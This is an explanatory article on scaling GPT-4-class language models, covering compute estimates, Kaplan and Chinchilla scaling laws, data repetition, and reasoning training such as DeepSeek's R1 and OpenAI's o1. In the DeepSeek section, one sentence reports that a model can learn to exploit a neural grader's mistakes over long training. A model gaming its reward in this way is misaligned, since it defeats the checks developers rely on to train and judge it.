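# Scaling Beyond GPT-4: What Larger Models and Added Reasoning Are Expected to Deliver

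## What it means to scale a GPT-4-class model and add reasoning

GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on March 14, 2023. Scaling such a model means building a successor with more adjustable numbers and training it on more text with more computing power. During 2023, people who followed the field conjectured that a much larger network with a "reasoning engine" on top would be dramatically more capable than GPT-4, though nobody could say at which tasks.

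The expectation had a recent precedent in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. On AP Calculus, an exam for American high-school students graded from 1 to 5, the score rose from 1 to 4. On AP English Literature it stayed at 2, and on Codeforces, a programming contest site, both models ranked below the fifth percentile. The improvement was large but uneven, and OpenAI published no explanation of why the bar exam score rose so much while the literature score didn't change.

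In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-3 had been good only at writing text, GPT-3.5 was useful in five to eight categories, and GPT-4 in dozens. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by 2024* (2023) reports his forecast that GPT-5 would work for "most things you might want to build," though he did not list them. He added that there was no guarantee of this and that OpenAI still had hard scientific problems to solve.

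### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A neural network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by. A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, produces a base model. In this stage, the network predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable.

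The compute needed for training follows the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, explains the 6 in its documentation, *Estimation*. Processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, adding another 4N.

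GPT-3, for example, was released in 2020 and has 175 billion parameters. *GPT-4 Predictions* gives its training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Dividing that by six times the parameter count gives about 300 billion tokens of training text. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would have quadrupled the compute. The next section covers fitted scaling laws, which are used to estimate how best to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens.

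### Loss and perplexity

Developers measure pretraining by its loss, the model's average surprise at text it has not seen:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave each correct token, given everything before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four equally likely tokens.

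Loss is an average over tokens, so the same fall in loss can reflect very different changes in ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and that a larger model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90%. The model has in effect learned to calculate, and its loss has fallen by 0.0045. The loss would fall by the same amount if every token became 0.45% more probable and no recognizable new skill appeared. Researchers can therefore forecast a larger model's loss well and still not know what it will be able to do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, but conceded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict."

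### How large GPT-4 was

OpenAI never published GPT-4's size. Its technical report omits the parameter count, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Outside estimates differed by more than a factor of ten. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated about 17 trillion parameters from OpenAI's published scaling curve, which would have required about 28 trillion training tokens. The news site Semafor, as relayed by The Decoder, reported one trillion parameters, citing eight anonymous sources. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight linked networks of 220 billion parameters each.

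The most detailed leak came in July from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. In such a model, parts of the network exist in several parallel versions, called experts, each with its own parameters. A small gating network picks a few experts for each token. GPT-4 reportedly has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and sends each token through two. Including the parts of the network that every token passes through, roughly 280 billion parameters are active for each token, the figure given in *Leaked Details on GPT-4*.

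The total of 1.8 trillion parameters therefore overstates the compute used per token more than sixfold. Only active parameters count in C ≈ 6ND, so the leaked figures imply training compute of 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2e25 FLOP. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would incorrectly give 1.4e26 FLOP.

OpenAI probably chose this design to reduce the cost of running the trained model. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) point out that a dense model uses all its parameters for every token it writes, so it has to fetch all of them from memory each time. They calculate that a dense model with a trillion parameters could not reach 33 tokens a second, enough for a fast reader, even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips.

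The usual figure for training compute is Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP, which is based on the hardware and the length of the run. The leak gives these as around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip would then have averaged about 100 trillion operations per second, a third of the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion. Epoch AI considers 30–50% of peak normal for large runs, so the figures are consistent, but this doesn't confirm them, because the hardware and parameter figures both come from secondhand reports. Epoch AI's documentation classes the GPT-4 entry as speculative, meaning its values may be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction, though the label reflects whichever of compute, parameters or data is least certain.

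A GPT-4-class model is one trained with roughly 2e25 FLOP. By late 2025, that was no longer a large amount of compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month.

### Chain of thought, reinforcement learning and inference compute

The "reasoning" half of the conjecture is based on a January 2022 finding by Google researchers that language models give better answers when a prompt leads them to work step by step. Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ illustrates this with a word problem in which apples change hands eight or nine times. A model that must give the final number immediately has to do the whole calculation at once, and its training text almost certainly never contained that calculation. If the model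 first writes out a chain of thought, noting that Susan has 11 apples, then 8, then 5, each step is easy and can build on the results already written down.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more frequent. OpenAI had used it on GPT-4 with human ratings as the reward, mainly to make the model follow instructions. This barely changed the model's ability. The base and tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, and OpenAI concluded that the exam results came mostly from pretraining. Reasoning training, which a later section describes, instead rewards the model for reaching an answer that can be checked.

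Answering also takes computation, about two operations per active parameter for every token. According to the leaked figures, GPT-4 needs 560 billion operations per token. A reply of 100 tokens takes 5.6e13 FLOP, and the same reply after 10,000 tokens of chain of thought takes about a hundred times as much. A user or developer can increase this inference compute without changing the model's size. Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy before joining OpenAI in 2023, thought a thousandfold increase might be worthwhile for a new cancer drug.

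### A search module or a single trained network

In 2023, most informed guesses were that a reasoning engine would be a separate component, modeled on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's search procedure played out thousands of possible continuations, using one network to propose promising moves and another to judge positions. Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, argued in an October 2023 interview that language models needed the same kind of search. He thought real creativity required a system to "search through spaces of possibilities and find these hidden gems."

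Some methods for adding reasoning already existed. OpenAI had tried generating 100 solutions to a school mathematics problem and having a second model, a verifier, choose the best. A small generator with a small verifier did about as well as a generator 30 times larger working alone. Researchers at Princeton and DeepMind had published Tree of Thoughts, a method that lets a language model explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the bad ones.

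Understanding AI uses a wedding seating puzzle to show why a model might need to backtrack. GPT-4 filled three of the five tables sensibly and then got stuck, because three of the six remaining guests had to sit at separate tables and only two tables were left. No single step had been a mistake, but the model needed to go back. The newsletter proposed a kind of backspace key, plus a record of the arrangements already tried. It judged that letting GPT-4 backtrack by writing more text would not scale well.

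In late November 2023, press reports suggested that OpenAI had something of the kind. The board had just dismissed Altman and taken him back. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said that a project called Q* (pronounced Q-star) could solve grade-school math problems when given vast computing resources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claimed abilities. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board's ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) noted that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Q* was an attempt at planning, and Understanding AI guessed that it combined a language model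 with AlphaGo-style search.

Taken at face value, the reported feat was not new. GPT-4 had scored 92% on a standard benchmark of grade-school math problems eight months earlier, although OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in the pretraining data. If Q* was important, it was because of its method.

The system OpenAI released in September 2024 was simpler, and close to the option Understanding AI had set aside. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 as a large language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering. A single network proposes steps, checks them and abandons approaches that fail, all in the text it writes.

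The work behind it was older than the Q* headlines. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first convincing results to mid-2023 and a research project called RLSlow. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime. This is a company executive's recollection from three years later, and the essay does not mention Q*, so any link between the two projects is a guess based on the dates. But the method he describes fits o1. RLSlow was meant to scale up training that unlocked "the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought."

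The word "unlocking" matters for the conjecture because reasoning training changes the base model's parameters, and how much it yields seems to depend on how good that model already is. A separate search module could have been switched off to measure its contribution. The notes to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, an interview with Brown, make the stronger claim that this kind of reasoning could only have come after GPT-4. It has also become harder for outsiders to estimate a model's size. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many undisclosed models from their benchmark scores, but it declined to do so for o1 because the extra computation at answering time also raises the scores.

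### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and a preview of o1, the first publicly available reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025. It was a larger base model without reasoning training, which makes it the closest thing to a public test of size alone. GPT-5, released in August 2025, brought reasoning to the free version of ChatGPT, although Epoch AI estimates that it took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Its rival Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and by November 17 Epoch AI was comparing it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

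## Training experiments on model size, data and compute

A run like GPT-4's costs too much to repeat at several sizes, so researchers train small models and extrapolate. They train a model for each combination of several model sizes and amounts of text, then measure its loss on text it has not seen. They fit a curve to the results, which may come from hundreds of models, and extend it to a size they have not trained. Someone can then test the curve by training a large model and comparing its loss with the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking the pattern of the errors as well as their size. Random errors are probably noise, but if a formula predicts too low a loss for every small model trained on a lot of text, it leaves out a real effect.

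Most of these curves are power laws, so making a model ten times larger multiplies the loss by the same factor whether the model starts with one million parameters or one billion.

### Kaplan's power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) established the method for measuring how a language model's loss depends on its size, training data and compute. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained networks of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages linked on Reddit. When a model had plenty of text and training time, its loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N reduced the loss by about 5%. Loss also followed power laws in data, with an exponent of −0.095, and in compute, with an exponent of −0.050. The network's shape had little effect on loss. With N fixed, varying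 the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

These exponents are so small that halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The laws were influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, so researchers could use small training runs to help predict the results of much larger ones.

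Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and training text. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this approach. Google DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and MT-NLG, with 530 billion, were each trained on roughly as much text as the smaller GPT-3, about 300 billion tokens.

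### Chinchilla and its correction

Two years later, a DeepMind team concluded that these models were far too large for the text they had seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

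- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss formed a valley, high for models that were too small and for models so large that they saw little text, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size.
- They fitted a formula for loss to all the runs at once.

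"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. These lower estimates imply that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold.

To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but weaker evidence for the exact exponent in the team's power law, since they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. They also saw signs that the best model size grows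 more slowly at high compute than the power law implied.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's result came from using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of its length. The learning rate sets how far the training program moves the parameters after each batch. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's original fitted exponent of 0.88, which his team had adjusted to 0.73, and then changed the setup step by step.

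| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Also count the compute of the network's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings to model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The learning-rate schedule made little difference, and the last row matches Chinchilla without any decay. The larger errors mostly affected the smallest models. Leaving the last layer out of the count understated their compute by up to 90%. The warm-up, when the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted so long that small models needed extra text to complete it. These errors changed the slope of the fitted line, which developers had extended to models a hundred times larger.

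Chinchilla's third method also contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI researchers, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula fitted those points poorly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The published constants were rounded too coarsely, and the fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, which the original team confirmed. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods. The Chinchilla paper's main recommendation therefore held, but many later authors had copied its incorrect constants.

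### The loss formula and a hundredfold increase in compute

The formula in question is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word of a human text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent every pattern in the language, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. A and B set the size of the terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

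The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 2e25 FLOP, N^α is about 7,800 and D^β is about 4,590. The size term is 406.4/7,800 = 0.052, the data term is 410.7/4,590 = 0.089, and the loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.089, or about 1.83. The table compares this model with larger ones. The last column uses the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, which are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

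| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 2e25 | 0.052 | 0.089 | 1.832 | 1.902 |
| Ten times the parameters | 2e26 | 0.024 | 0.089 | 1.803 | 1.874 |
| Ten times the tokens | 2e26 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 1.789 | 1.882 |
| Ten times both | 2e27 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 1.761 | 1.855 |

With the published constants, increasing compute a hundredfold halves the reducible loss, from 0.142 to 0.071, but total loss falls by only 4% and perplexity drops from 6.2 to 5.8. Adding parameters alone soon stops helping. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 12 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.779, which is worse than that of the model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

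With the corrected constants, the gain shrinks to 2.5% and extra parameters help more than extra text, reversing the order of the two middle rows. The order changes because the starting model has 43 tokens per parameter, which is too few if the best ratio is 70 and too many if it is 20.

The example is illustrative and does not estimate GPT-4's own loss. OpenAI used different text, and losses on different texts or with different tokenizers are not comparable. The formula describes dense models, whereas GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts. The example uses GPT-4's reported active parameters, and using the full 1.8 trillion would lower the first loss to 1.81. The example also extrapolates far beyond the models used to fit the constants. The largest of those had around 16 billion parameters, and the largest model in the table has about 175 times as many.

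### Forecasts checked against large runs

OpenAI made a similar forecast of GPT-4's final loss. Its researchers trained smaller models by the same methods, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, or about 2e21 FLOP if the usual estimate is right. They fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss the curve approaches as compute grows. They measured loss on code from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was not in the training data. The researchers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using its partial results. The final loss almost exactly matched the prediction.

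This is the strongest single piece of evidence that loss stays predictable up to GPT-4's scale, but OpenAI released it only as a chart, without the fitted constants. (OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems, which belongs with the studies of abilities.)

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, ran a more open test in 2026. *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of its models, reports that the team registered a forecast of the final loss for a 1e23 FLOP run before seeing the result. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of it. That error is small even compared with the 2.5–4% gain in the worked example, though the run used about 200 times less compute than GPT-4's.

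Marin's next large run, a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, was harder to forecast. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) compared two forecasts of its loss with 14 measurements taken during training. Marin's official scaling law, extrapolated from four smaller runs, missed by 0.058 on average. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only slightly more, 0.071, although the two losses were measured on different texts. Li and Liu's forecast missed by only 0.022, but it also used five early measurements from the run itself. Without them, their method missed by 0.079. These results cover only the first 15% of training, and the final error may differ.

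The formula itself causes some of the error. Chinchilla's version adds the size term and the data term as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, found that increasing parameters and text together lowers loss by more than the two separate effects added up. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

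With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The team fitted both versions to small runs and predicted three larger ones of about 1e22 FLOP. The Chinchilla version was off by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. On the largest runs in another collection, however, the errors were nearly the same, at 2.5% and 2.3%. The Chinchilla formula was least accurate for models with an unusually high or low number of tokens per parameter. The optimal number of tokens per parameter also differs between the two formulas, by a factor of 100 at the compute of today's largest models.

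### Repeated text and better text

Ten times GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens would be 130 trillion, and a later section discusses whether that much usable text exists. If it doesn't, a developer can train on the same text in several passes, called epochs. The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, so researchers have had to measure separately how much a repeated token helps compared with a new one.

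Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Further repetition helped less and less, and after about 16 epochs there was little left to gain. The team replaced D in the loss formula with an effective number of tokens:

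D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Training for four epochs on the same text is equivalent to training on 3.7U new tokens, and no amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16U.

By this formula, repeating text would raise the loss of the hundredfold run in the worked example very little. Ten passes over 12 trillion tokens count as 93 trillion new tokens, which gives a loss of 1.764, compared with 1.761 without repetition. This calculation leaves out a second adjustment that Muennighoff and colleagues make for models too large for their training text.

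That omission could matter, because large models overfit, learning peculiarities of the repeated text that don't carry over to new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that loss can rise with repetition, which the earlier formula cannot represent. They add to the loss a penalty that grows with the number of repeats (R) and the number of parameters per unique token (N/U). In its simplest form, the penalty is P · R · N/U, where P is a fitted constant.

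A test of the new law's fullest version compared it with Muennighoff's law, using the model size and number of epochs that each predicted to be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP. Muennighoff's law predicted 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 19.3. The new law predicted 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, which gave a perplexity of 17.7. Stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

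These results come from small models trained on very little text. The winning model had 4.4 parameters per unique token, while the hundredfold run with repeated text would have 0.23. If this ratio matters in the same way at that scale, each repeat of the text would do much less harm. Nobody has published a test of this near GPT-4's scale.

Developers can also use a model to rewrite existing text or generate new text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives each resulting token a value between zero and one, where a fresh token counts as one. That value depends on the method, the model's size and how much derived text a developer has already added. In the paper's formula, a given collection of text limits how low the loss can go, even with unlimited compute.

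The type of text matters as well as the amount. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into ordinary text, the effect on language tasks was like doubling the amount of text. Li and Liu forecast the losses of larger models trained on different data mixtures, and hiding which mixture each model had used made the forecast errors nearly eight times larger. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the DeepSeek team found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. A scaling law therefore applies to a particular mixture of text and changes when a developer improves that mixture.

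### Sparse models and better training methods

GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture of experts, also called a sparse model. A formula with a single parameter count N cannot describe such a model properly, because the inactive parameters add to what the model can store but not to the compute per token.

Early experiments suggested that the benefit of extra experts fades as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this result underestimated sparse models, because the experiments had trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Later work supports their view. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reviews studies in which sparse models, some with more than 50 billion parameters, matched or beat dense ones while using the same or less compute per token.

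*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds two terms for sparsity to the Chinchilla formula and tests the result on models larger than those used to fit it. At every compute budget, sparser models could reach a lower loss. The best of them had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Total size is therefore a poor predictor of how much better a new model should be.

Training methods also change the curves. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much more models could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with better methods. They combined repeated text, stronger regularization (techniques that reduce overfitting, such as weight decay), larger models and ensembling (training several models separately and combining their predictions). According to their fitted curves, the standard method would need about five times as much text to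 reach the same loss. They then trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the ensemble, to imitate it, and this model kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. Their formulas imply similar savings with more text, but 200 million tokens is about 1/65,000 of GPT-4's reported training set.

Poor tuning can make scale look more valuable than it is. It raises loss more in small models than in large ones, so the curve of loss against model size becomes too steep. When Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate to each model, loss fell considerably in small runs but only slightly in larger ones. Gradually decaying the learning rate helped at every scale they tried.

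### The unknown floor

Researchers infer E, the loss floor, from how the curve bends, because no experiment measures it directly. Different formulas can bend in almost the same way over the range tested. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. The Chinchilla formula had an average error of 1.03% and implied a floor of 0.22, while a more flexible formula had an average error of 0.82% and implied a floor of zero. The small difference in fit is weak evidence that loss on code could fall to zero.

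Including the floor also changes the fitted exponents. Nearly every study that leaves it out finds that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). At that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute would reduce loss by 21%. The Chinchilla formula gives 4% in the worked example, because most of the loss there is already floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their straight lines had to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it in their data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that formulas with a floor fit much better and have far larger exponents, which means the reducible part of the loss is smaller but falls faster than the early papers suggested.

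The loss floor in the corrected Chinchilla formula is 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. By the same formula, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower loss by 0.047. The uncertainty in the floor barely affects predictions for small models, but it is more than half as large as the improvement expected from a much larger model.

### From loss to abilities

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives some idea of what a 4% fall in loss can mean. On a test set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher's perplexity was 7.75 and Chinchilla's was 7.16, which makes Chinchilla's loss about 4% lower. Some of that difference may come from test text that had leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set. Chinchilla also scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the 57-subject exam, so a small fall in loss can go with a clear gain in measured knowledge.

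The gain was uneven, however. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The loss formula could not have predicted which four. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) finds that loss also improved by different amounts in different fields of knowledge as compute grew from 1e18 to 1e20 FLOP. Some behavior hardly changed between Gopher and Chinchilla. When Hoffmann and colleagues had both models write 25,000 passages without a prompt, an automatic classifier rated the two sets about equally toxic.

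Test scores can also stay flat while loss improves. In Marin's experiments, models scored close to chance on standard benchmarks until training compute reached about 1e21 FLOP, even though the probability they gave to the correct answers was already rising smoothly.

The formulas also cover only half of the 2023 conjecture, because N and D describe pretraining. Neither changes when a developer adds reasoning training or lets a model write a longer chain of thought.

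## Experiments on reasoning training and thinking time

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model. The developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, has it write many chains of thought for each one, and adjusts its parameters so that chains leading to correct answers become more likely. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gives few details of its method, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives far more.

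### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from its base model V3 and skipped the usual stage of showing the model worked solutions, because it suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model could find. Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, in fields such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. A program graded every answer, by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code against tests. Answers also earned an equally weighted reward for keeping the reasoning between the right markers.
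3. The training program compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
4. It shifted the parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison within each group gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization. Each answer i gets a score called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

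Here r is the reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is almost 4, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

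The method therefore depends on what the base model can already do. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and if it solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer.

The training program changes the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the answers:

J = min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Once a good answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it even more likely brings no further benefit, which stops one batch from changing the model too much. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β is the weight of that penalty. DeepSeek set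 β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem contest for strong American high-school students, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length, and the model increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped, so some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

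R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and later added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to grade reasoning, because the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes over a long training run.

### OpenAI's two curves

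OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME in September 2024, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. The compute axes are logarithmic and the points in each chart lie close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by a similar number of percentage points.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version of the charts shows relative amounts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated from that version that a hundredfold increase in reasoning training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in thinking raised it from about 20% to 80%. The absolute amounts of compute remain unknown and probably differ greatly between training and thinking. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a post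 on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a company can stay in business after spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but not if it spends that much on each answer.

On a single try, o1 solved 74% of the AIME problems. OpenAI has reported both 9% and 12% for GPT-4o, one of its models without reasoning training. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, according to loss records discussed in a later section, so a better base model probably explains little of the difference.

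Extra tries also helped o1 more than GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 9% to 13%. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised o1's score to 93%.

The improvement varied widely by subject. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 93% in physics, where GPT-4o had scored 60%. In biology the score rose only from 62% to 69%. For some writing tasks, human raters did not prefer o1's preview version to GPT-4o.

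### Trading model size for thinking time

Research on the tradeoff between training and thinking time predates reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using the training method of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and later varied how many positions some of them searched before each move, from 1 to 512.

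On the largest board, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search compute at the same playing strength. Jones had expected thinking to need much less compute than training. His explanation for the similar amounts is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. Hex is an easy case, though, because its simple rules let a program simulate every continuation exactly.

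In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the same trade-off in a language model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. The model could think longer either by writing several solutions while a second model scored each step and guided the search, or by repeatedly revising its own answer. Both methods needed special training. Even after training, the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the team needed a verifier or a majority vote to pick the best version.

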